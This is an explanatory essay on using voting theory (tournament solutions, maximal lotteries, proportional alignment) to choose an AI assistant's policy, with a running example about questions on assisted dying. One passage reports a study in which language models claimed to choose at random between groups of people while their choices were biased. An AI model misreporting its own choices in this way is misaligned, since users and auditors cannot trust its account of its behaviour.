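### Do preferences over AI responses really cycle?

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* shows that cycles become almost certain under random rankings as the number of responses grows, and extends this result to cases where some responses are more popular than others. In this model, each response has a weight, and each labeler builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing one of the remaining responses, with heavier responses more likely to be drawn first. If there are at least three labelers and the weights stay within fixed limits, the probability that the majorities contain no cycle shrinks exponentially with the number of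 responses. The probability of a Condorcet winner shrinks more slowly. With three labelers, quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves it.

These cycles come from the small number of labelers. If *x* has twice the weight of *y*, each labeler has a two-thirds chance of ranking *x* higher. The majority then prefers *x* 74% of the time with three labelers, and more than 99.9% of the time with 101. In a large enough population, the majority prefers the response with the greater weight in each pair, so there are no cycles if no two weights are equal. In the theorem, the number of labelers stays fixed while the number of responses grows without limit, so chance eventually creates a cycle.

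The theorem is therefore a good reason not to trust a few labelers to rank many similar responses. It is much weaker evidence that the public's preferences cycle. The theorem's model leaves out blocs with opposing views, such as those in the running example, which can create a cycle however many people vote. The paper also acknowledges that labelers usually rank only a few responses, and that developers normally stop training before fully optimizing the AI.

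Evidence from real preferences is less direct. Dong and colleagues studied ratings of jokes (the Jester dataset), rankings of sushi (Sushi) and comparisons of chatbot answers (MT-Bench). They divided a reward model's error into two parts. One arises because the model can't tell some responses apart, and the other because no set of scores fits the combined preferences. As the model distinguished more responses, the first part shrank and the second grew, and the total error was often lowest at an intermediate point.

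The second kind of error can occur without a cycle. Suppose 60% of people prefer *p* to *q*, 60% prefer *q* to *r*, and 60% prefer *p* to *r*. These majorities don't form a cycle, but scores that fit the first two shares would predict 69% for the third. The error therefore shows that a single score for each option simplifies people's preferences, but it doesn't show that majority preferences cycle.

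In the LMArena votes that Khalaf and colleagues analyzed, no model beat the one that the ordinary maximal lottery chose, so cycles may not matter much when people compare whole AI models. But these votes cover many prompts, so preferences among the responses to a particular prompt could still cycle.

How often such cycles occur remains uncertain, and ordinary training data contain too few labels for each pair to measure this well. Suppose two thirds of people prefer *x* to *y*, two thirds prefer *y* to *z*, and two thirds prefer *x* to *z*. If a different person labels each pair, the three labels form a cycle 22% of the time, even though the majority preferences do not. A reliable estimate would require many people to compare every pair among at least three responses to the same prompt.

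## Which of these solutions could defensibly pick an AI's behavior?

Suppose a developer wants a written policy for how an AI assistant should respond when a user asks which side is right about assisted dying. The five options in the running example can represent five possible policies.

| Option | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| *a* | sets out the main arguments on both sides without taking a side |
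| *b* | gives only facts, such as what the law is in different countries |
| *c* | gives its own view, with reasons |
| *d* | asks questions that help users work out their own view |
| *e* | declines to discuss the question |

The three blocs might have these reasons for their rankings. Bloc 1 wants information, so it ranks *a* and *b* highest and *e* last. Bloc 2 wants help reaching an answer, so it ranks *c* and *d* highest. It ranks *b* last because it thinks a selection of facts can hide an opinion. Bloc 3 wants the assistant to influence people as little as possible, so it ranks *e* and *b* highest and *c* last.

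The top cycle keeps all five policies. The uncovered set and the Banks set exclude only the refusal, *e*. The minimal covering set and the bipartisan set also exclude *c*, the policy of giving an opinion. None of the five sets narrows the choice among *a*, *b* and *d*.

### One policy, or an answer each time?

The developer could hold one vote on the policies and train the assistant to follow the result. Or it could combine people's preferences over possible answers to each prompt, as RLHF and NLHF do. Halpern and colleagues note that writing a list of principles for an AI also requires choosing among principles. The Collective Constitutional AI project draws up such a list through public deliberation, according to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026).

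Tournament solutions suit a vote on policies better than a vote on individual answers. Five policies make ten pairs, and a respondent can easily rank all five. A hundred possible answers to a single prompt make 4,950 pairs, and the next prompt needs a new set of comparisons. A trained model has to predict most of those results, so any guarantee about the choice set depends on how accurate its predictions are.

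However, people may approve of a policy and then dislike the answers it produces, so respondents should see sample answers written under each policy before they rank the policies.

A vote on policies also makes it easier to exclude a policy that everyone likes less than another. Even the four sets that normally exclude such a policy can keep it if different people judge different pairs. Suppose everyone prefers *x* to *y*. If each respondent ranks all the policies, everyone in the sample prefers *x* to *y*, so *x* covers *y* in the sample. If different respondents judge different pairs, *y* might beat some *z* that beats *x* in the sample, so *x* would no longer cover *y*.

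All five solutions are easy to compute when there are only five policies. With thousands of possible answers, computation matters, and the Banks set is the only one of the five solutions without a fast method.

### Near-copies

Someone could submit several versions of the same policy, and language models produce many near-copies anyway. Halpern and colleagues add that the number of versions depends on how developers sampled and filtered the answers as well as on what people prefer.

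Adding an exact copy of an option does not change which other options are in the uncovered set, the Banks set, the minimal covering set or the bipartisan set. It also does not change the other options' probabilities in a maximal lottery. But Halpern and colleagues warn that a near-copy can change a maximal lottery, no matter how close the copy is.

For example, suppose 501 of 1,001 people prefer *x* to *y*, and someone adds *x*′, a rewording of *x*. Five hundred people rank both versions above *y*, 500 rank both below it, and one person ranks *x* first, *y* second and *x*′ third. Then *x* still beats *y*, but *y* beats *x*′, each by one vote. If 501 people prefer *x*′ to *x*, the three options form a cycle. Every tournament solution must now return all three, and *y*'s probability in the maximal lottery rises from zero to 1/3.

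This depends on the contest between *x* and *y* being extremely close. In the running example, every majority is two thirds, so a rewording of *a* has the same wins and losses as *a* unless more than a sixth of the public ranks some rival between the two versions. If the wins and losses are the same, any rule that uses only the tournament treats the rewording as an exact copy. This is an advantage of ignoring margins, since small differences between the versions can still slightly shift a margin-based lottery.

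Evidence from other voting rules suggests near-copies cause less trouble in practice than in theory. In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) studied instant-runoff voting, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule. Exact copies can't upset any of these rules, but with four or more options, even a near-copy that almost every voter ranks next to the original can change the result under each one. In data from Scottish elections, deliberation experiments and figure skating competitions, however, the more alike two similar options were, the less often removing one changed the outcome. Delemazure did not test the five sets, so this evidence is indirect.

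Khalaf and colleagues show that if a new version never does better than the original against any opponent, including the original itself, adding it to a maximal lottery leaves the other options' probabilities unchanged. In the example with 1,001 people, *x*′ changes those probabilities because it beats *x* but does worse than *x* against *y*.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) sets a stricter requirement for reward models, that adding a near-copy of a response should barely change any response's score. Standard reward learning does not meet this requirement. The paper also notes that stable scores are not always desirable, because adding more responses may improve the scores if the original data were unrepresentative.

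### When majorities are only estimates

A developer can ask only a sample of people, and the sample may show the wrong winner in some pairs. *Soft Tournament Equilibrium* (2026) bounds this risk. If there are *m* options, *k* people judge each pair, and every true majority is at least Δ away from an even split, the chance that the sample gets any majority wrong is at most *m*(*m* − 1)*e*^(−2*k*Δ²).

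With five policies and two-thirds majorities, 108 judgments of each pair are enough to keep this chance below 5%. If the closest majority is 52% to 48%, the bound requires about 7,500. Smaller samples may be enough, since the bound is conservative. The bound also applies when the same respondents rank all the policies.

If every majority in the sample matches the public's, any tournament solution gives the same result for both. A margin-based lottery can still differ, because the sample's margins will usually be slightly off.

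The bound assumes that respondents are a random sample of the people whose preferences count. A larger sample doesn't correct for recruiting too many people from one country or age group.

A mistake in a close contest may do little harm. Suppose people prefer options that are closer to them, and a sample shows *x* beating *y* when only 48% of people prefer *x*. Then *x*'s average distance from people is at most about 3.17 times *y*'s, compared with the earlier limit of three for a true win. *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (2025) uses this idea to prove a bound for the option with the most wins in an estimated tournament, and the bound weakens gradually as the estimates get worse.

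### How many results would have to change?

An option's **margin of victory** is the smallest number of pairwise results that would have to be reversed to remove it from the chosen set. The earlier comparison of the uncovered options counted these reversals. For a rejected option, the margin is the smallest number of reversals that would add it to the set, written as a negative number.

In the running example, the figures given earlier for the uncovered set hold for all five sets. Removing *a* takes two reversals, such as reversing both of *d*'s losses. Removing any other chosen policy takes only one, the reversal of *a*'s loss to *d*. Bringing *c* or *e* into any set that excludes it also takes one reversal.

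A reversal here would require more than a sixth of the public to change sides, so the choice sets are less fragile than they look from those numbers. The developer should therefore also consider how close each majority is. *Refining Tournament Solutions via Margin of Victory* allows for this by weighting each result according to how hard it is to reverse.

The paper also shows how the measure behaves for three of the five sets when every result has the same weight.

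| Set | Removing a chosen option from *m* options | Bringing in a rejected option |
|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | fast to calculate | always takes one reversal |
| Uncovered set | fast to calculate | takes at most log₂ *m* reversals, rounded up |
| Banks set | NP-hard to calculate | takes at most log₂ *m* reversals, rounded up |

The logarithm arises because every option outside a small group can lose to at least one option in it. The first member of the group is the option with the most wins, which beats at least half the others. The next is the one with the most wins among the options still unbeaten, and so on. If a rejected option beat every member of this group, it would reach every other option in at most two steps and so be uncovered.

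With 1,000 possible answers, reversing ten of the almost half a million pairwise results is enough to bring any covered answer into the uncovered set, so an exclusion is hard to trust when a model has predicted most of those results.

Brill and colleagues also prove that, for the sets in the table, an option never has a lower margin of victory than any option it covers. Neither paper gives results for the minimal covering set or the bipartisan set.

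### Reasons for the people who lose

A third of the public in the example wants the assistant to decline, and the developer owes them an explanation. *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions* (Contet, Grandi and Mengin, 2026) reviews research on procedural justice suggesting that people accept unfavorable decisions more readily when they think the process was fair. Other studies cited in the paper found that publishing all the data is not enough to create trust. Those findings concern elections and public authorities, so they may not carry over to AI companies.

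An earlier paper by Contet and colleagues looked for the fewest pairwise results that prove an option must win. The 2026 paper looks for the fewest that prove an option must lose, whatever the remaining results are. Such an option is called a **necessary loser**.

For the uncovered set, *m* − 1 results are enough to exclude a policy. In the example, four of the ten results exclude *e*: *a* beats *e*, *b* and *c*, and *d* beats *e*. The developer could say, "More people want arguments than a refusal. A refusal might still beat only giving facts and giving an opinion, and more people want arguments than either of those."

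A proof for the top cycle can be much longer, because it has to show that every member of some group beats everything outside it. With ten policies, that can take 25 results, compared with nine for the uncovered set.

Contet and colleagues do not discuss the minimal covering set, but seven results are enough to explain which alternatives it selects in the example. In three of them, *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *d* and *d* beats *a*. Because *a* and *d* both beat *e*, *a* covers *e* when *e* is added to those three. Similarly, because *a* and *b* both beat *c*, *b* covers *c* when *c* is added to the three. The same seven results also determine the bipartisan set, which always lies inside the minimal covering set.

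Supporters of *c* could object that *d* stays even though two thirds of people prefer *c* to *d*. The reply is that *d* beats *a*, which *c* fails to do, and that *b* beats *c* and does at least as well as *c* against each remaining policy. This explanation is reasonable but harder to accept than the one for *e*. Bloc 2 would also have to be persuaded, and it likes *c* best and *b* least.

### Should the assistant choose at random?

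The bipartisan set comes with a lottery that gives *a*, *b* and *d* a probability of 1/3 each. The developer could draw one policy and keep it, or have the assistant draw one for each conversation.

Drawing at random for each conversation avoids imposing one group's favorite on everyone. If the developer chose *a*, bloc 1 would always get its first choice and bloc 3 its fourth. With the lottery, bloc 3 gets its second, third or fourth choice. Random answers also preserve variety, which Halpern and colleagues consider particularly valuable for creative work. Someone who asks for story ideas gains little from getting the majority's favorite every time.

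But the lottery does not treat the blocs evenly, since it sometimes picks bloc 1's favorite and never picks the favorites of the other two. It is also unclear whether people would prefer the lottery to *a*. Bloc 3 would and bloc 1 would not, while bloc 2 would have to weigh a chance of *d*, its second choice, against an equal chance of *b*, its last. Brandl and colleagues quote an advocate of maximal lotteries who thought nothing could be fairer, but wanted public opinion to be consulted, and perhaps educated, before anyone used them.

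Another objection is that the lottery would treat people with the same question differently, giving one user arguments and another only facts. Both had the same chances beforehand, but this may not satisfy someone who needed the arguments. A user who dislikes the first answer can also start a new conversation. After five conversations, a user has an 87% chance of having met any particular one of the three policies, so the lottery favors people who are persistent or know how it works.

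The developer could avoid both problems by using each policy for everyone in turn, perhaps for a month at a time. All users would then get the same treatment on any given day and could know in advance what to expect. But someone who asks only once would still get whichever policy was in force.

Random behavior is also harder to audit. If an assistant should always follow *a*, an auditor can find a failure in a single conversation. But if it should follow *a* one third of the time, the auditor needs about 200 conversations to notice that it does so 40% of the time.

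An assistant's claim to have chosen at random is poor evidence that it did. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) tested ten language models on five sets of questions about social bias, where each model had to choose between two groups of people. For cases where the model claimed to have picked at random, the paper used a measure on which 50% means a random choice and 100% means always choosing the same group. The result was above 50% in 45 of the 50 combinations of model and question set, and in one of them it was 100%.

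To address this problem, a developer can select the policy with an ordinary random number generator and record each draw. Auditors can then check the draws separately from whether the assistant followed the selected policy. This answers most of the objection about auditing but leaves the one about unequal treatment unanswered.

### A comparison from AI evaluation

Khalaf and colleagues use maximal lotteries to compare AI models, not to choose a model's behavior. They treat the models with positive probability in a maximal lottery as a top tier, which they call the bipartisan set, although they calculate it from margins. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) also evaluates AI systems with a method that exact copies can't distort.

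Here the lottery produces a shortlist, and nobody has to receive a random answer. Different users can choose different models from the shortlist. The same approach would work for policies *a*, *b* and *d* if the developer let users choose among them.

The evaluation results also show that a combined vote can hide disagreement between groups. In the LMArena votes, Khalaf and colleagues looked at the five pairs of models on which language groups disagreed most. When they drew two different groups at random, in proportion to their votes, the groups' majorities favored different models 42% to 47% of the time. Their remedy, the robust lottery mentioned earlier, protects whichever group does worst. A developer can limit how far the assumed mix of groups may differ from the one in the data. Allowing larger differences improved results for the worst-off groups and slightly reduced them for the best-off.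 It also made the lottery more reliable on new votes, narrowing the gap between its win rates on the original votes and on new ones from about six percentage points to two.

In the running example, the fully robust version gives *a*, *c* and *e* a probability of 1/3 each. Each bloc's favorite beats every other policy within that bloc, so the only way to help the worst-off bloc is to give its favorite more probability. Protecting groups can therefore lead to very different choices from respecting overall majorities, since the robust lottery uses both policies that the bipartisan set excludes, and neither *b* nor *d*.

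### What majorities leave out

Pairwise results don't measure how strongly people feel. Two thirds of the public may slightly prefer arguments to a refusal, while some people in bloc 3 may care a great deal because a relative is considering assisted dying.

Collecting a little more information can help. According to research that Halpern and colleagues review, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can reveal how different kinds of preference are distributed in the population, provided those preferences have a suitable structure. The time people take to decide may also indicate how strongly they feel. In a vote on policies, the developer could ask people how strongly they feel, but they would then have a reason to exaggerate.

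A majority may also prefer a policy that violates someone's rights, such as giving worse medical information to members of one religion. No tournament solution can detect this, because a tournament doesn't record what the options are. The developer should remove such policies before the vote. Removing them afterward might leave no policy to choose, and even a rejected policy can keep another in the uncovered set or the Banks set, as *e* does for *c*.

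The third problem is that the same people may lose every time. Suppose a developer holds separate votes on a hundred contested kinds of request, and the same 60% of the public agrees on the best policy for each. The majority's favorite policy in each vote is a Condorcet winner, so all five sets choose it alone, and the other 40% could lose all one hundred votes.

### Giving each group its share

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different standard, **population-proportional alignment**, which requires an option's probability to be at least some positive fraction of the share of people who rank it first. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another, RLHF and NLHF without a penalty always return the first. A fully proportional method returns the second 49% of the time. Its probabilities also change gradually as opinion shifts, whereas the other methods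 switch completely at 50%.

Kim and colleagues' second condition is meant to limit what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. It caps the probability that a group can obtain for its favorite option, and the cap rises with the group's share of the population. Random dictatorship, which follows a randomly chosen person's first choice, fully satisfies both conditions. Borda's rule and maximal lotteries satisfy neither.

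Pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to carry out random dictatorship. Suppose half the people rank three options *xyz* and the other half rank them *zyx*. Every pair is tied, and nobody ranks *y* first. If half instead rank them *yxz* and half *zxy*, every pair is still tied, but half the people rank *y* first. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which first-choice shares are consistent with the comparisons and base the probabilities on those.

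In the running example, we can infer very little from the comparisons about what share of people rank each option first. The people who rank an option first all prefer it to every rival, so their share can't exceed the option's worst result in any comparison. That worst result is one third for all five policies, so the upper limit is the same for the three favorites as for *b* and *d*, which nobody ranks first.

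A developer choosing among written policies can avoid this problem by asking people for their first choice. Full proportionality would then give *a*, *c* and *e* a probability of 1/3 each, the same as the robust lottery.

Proportionality is a serious alternative when people repeatedly lose under majority rule, but it has drawbacks. The assistant would decline a third of the time, although two thirds of the public rank that policy fourth or last. Proportionality considers only first choices, so *d* gets no share, even though nobody ranks it last. It also gives a share to small groups with harmful aims. If 1% of people want the assistant to insult users who ask about assisted dying, full proportionality would produce 10,000 insults in every million such conversations. Proportional methods therefore need limits on the menu of policies at least as much as majority rule does.

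Kim and colleagues also describe a parameter that moves the method gradually between proportional probabilities and choosing the Condorcet winner, but someone still has to decide on its value.

### How far should the vote decide?

The vote gives the developer good grounds for excluding *e* as a default. More people prefer *a*, which also beats everything *e* beats, and anyone can check this from four results. Using the uncovered set this way is defensible for any AI policy people have voted on, provided the majorities aren't too close and none of the options violates people's rights.

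The case for excluding *c* is weaker because it depends on accepting that a win over *e* should no longer count once *e* is out. A developer that accepts this can use the minimal covering set. One that has doubts can keep *c* on the list, but the list will be longer and someone might nominate a weak policy just to protect another.

The bipartisan set would exclude more policies than the minimal covering set in some cases, but those exclusions are harder to explain. With the minimal covering set, the developer can always name one remaining policy that covers the excluded one, while with the bipartisan set it may only be able to point to a weighted average. A weighted average is good enough for a shortlist of AI models, but less suitable for explaining to people why the assistant will never do what they want.

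The top cycle may be useful as a first filter if organized groups are likely to vote strategically, since it is the hardest of the five to manipulate. The Banks set is of little use here, because its main justification concerns legislatures that vote on amendments in a fixed order.

Although *a* has a higher margin of victory than *b* and *d*, nothing in the tournament justifies choosing it over them. The developer could let each user choose among them, an approach that *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* calls steerable pluralism. The vote would then determine only what users can choose from, and perhaps the default. This works best when an answer mainly affects the person who asked. Halpern and colleagues warn that too much personalization can narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views.

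The developer could also write a sixth policy that combines facts, arguments and questions in one answer. It might beat the other five, but bloc 3 could object that a longer answer has more influence, so the developer would have to put the new policy to a vote too.
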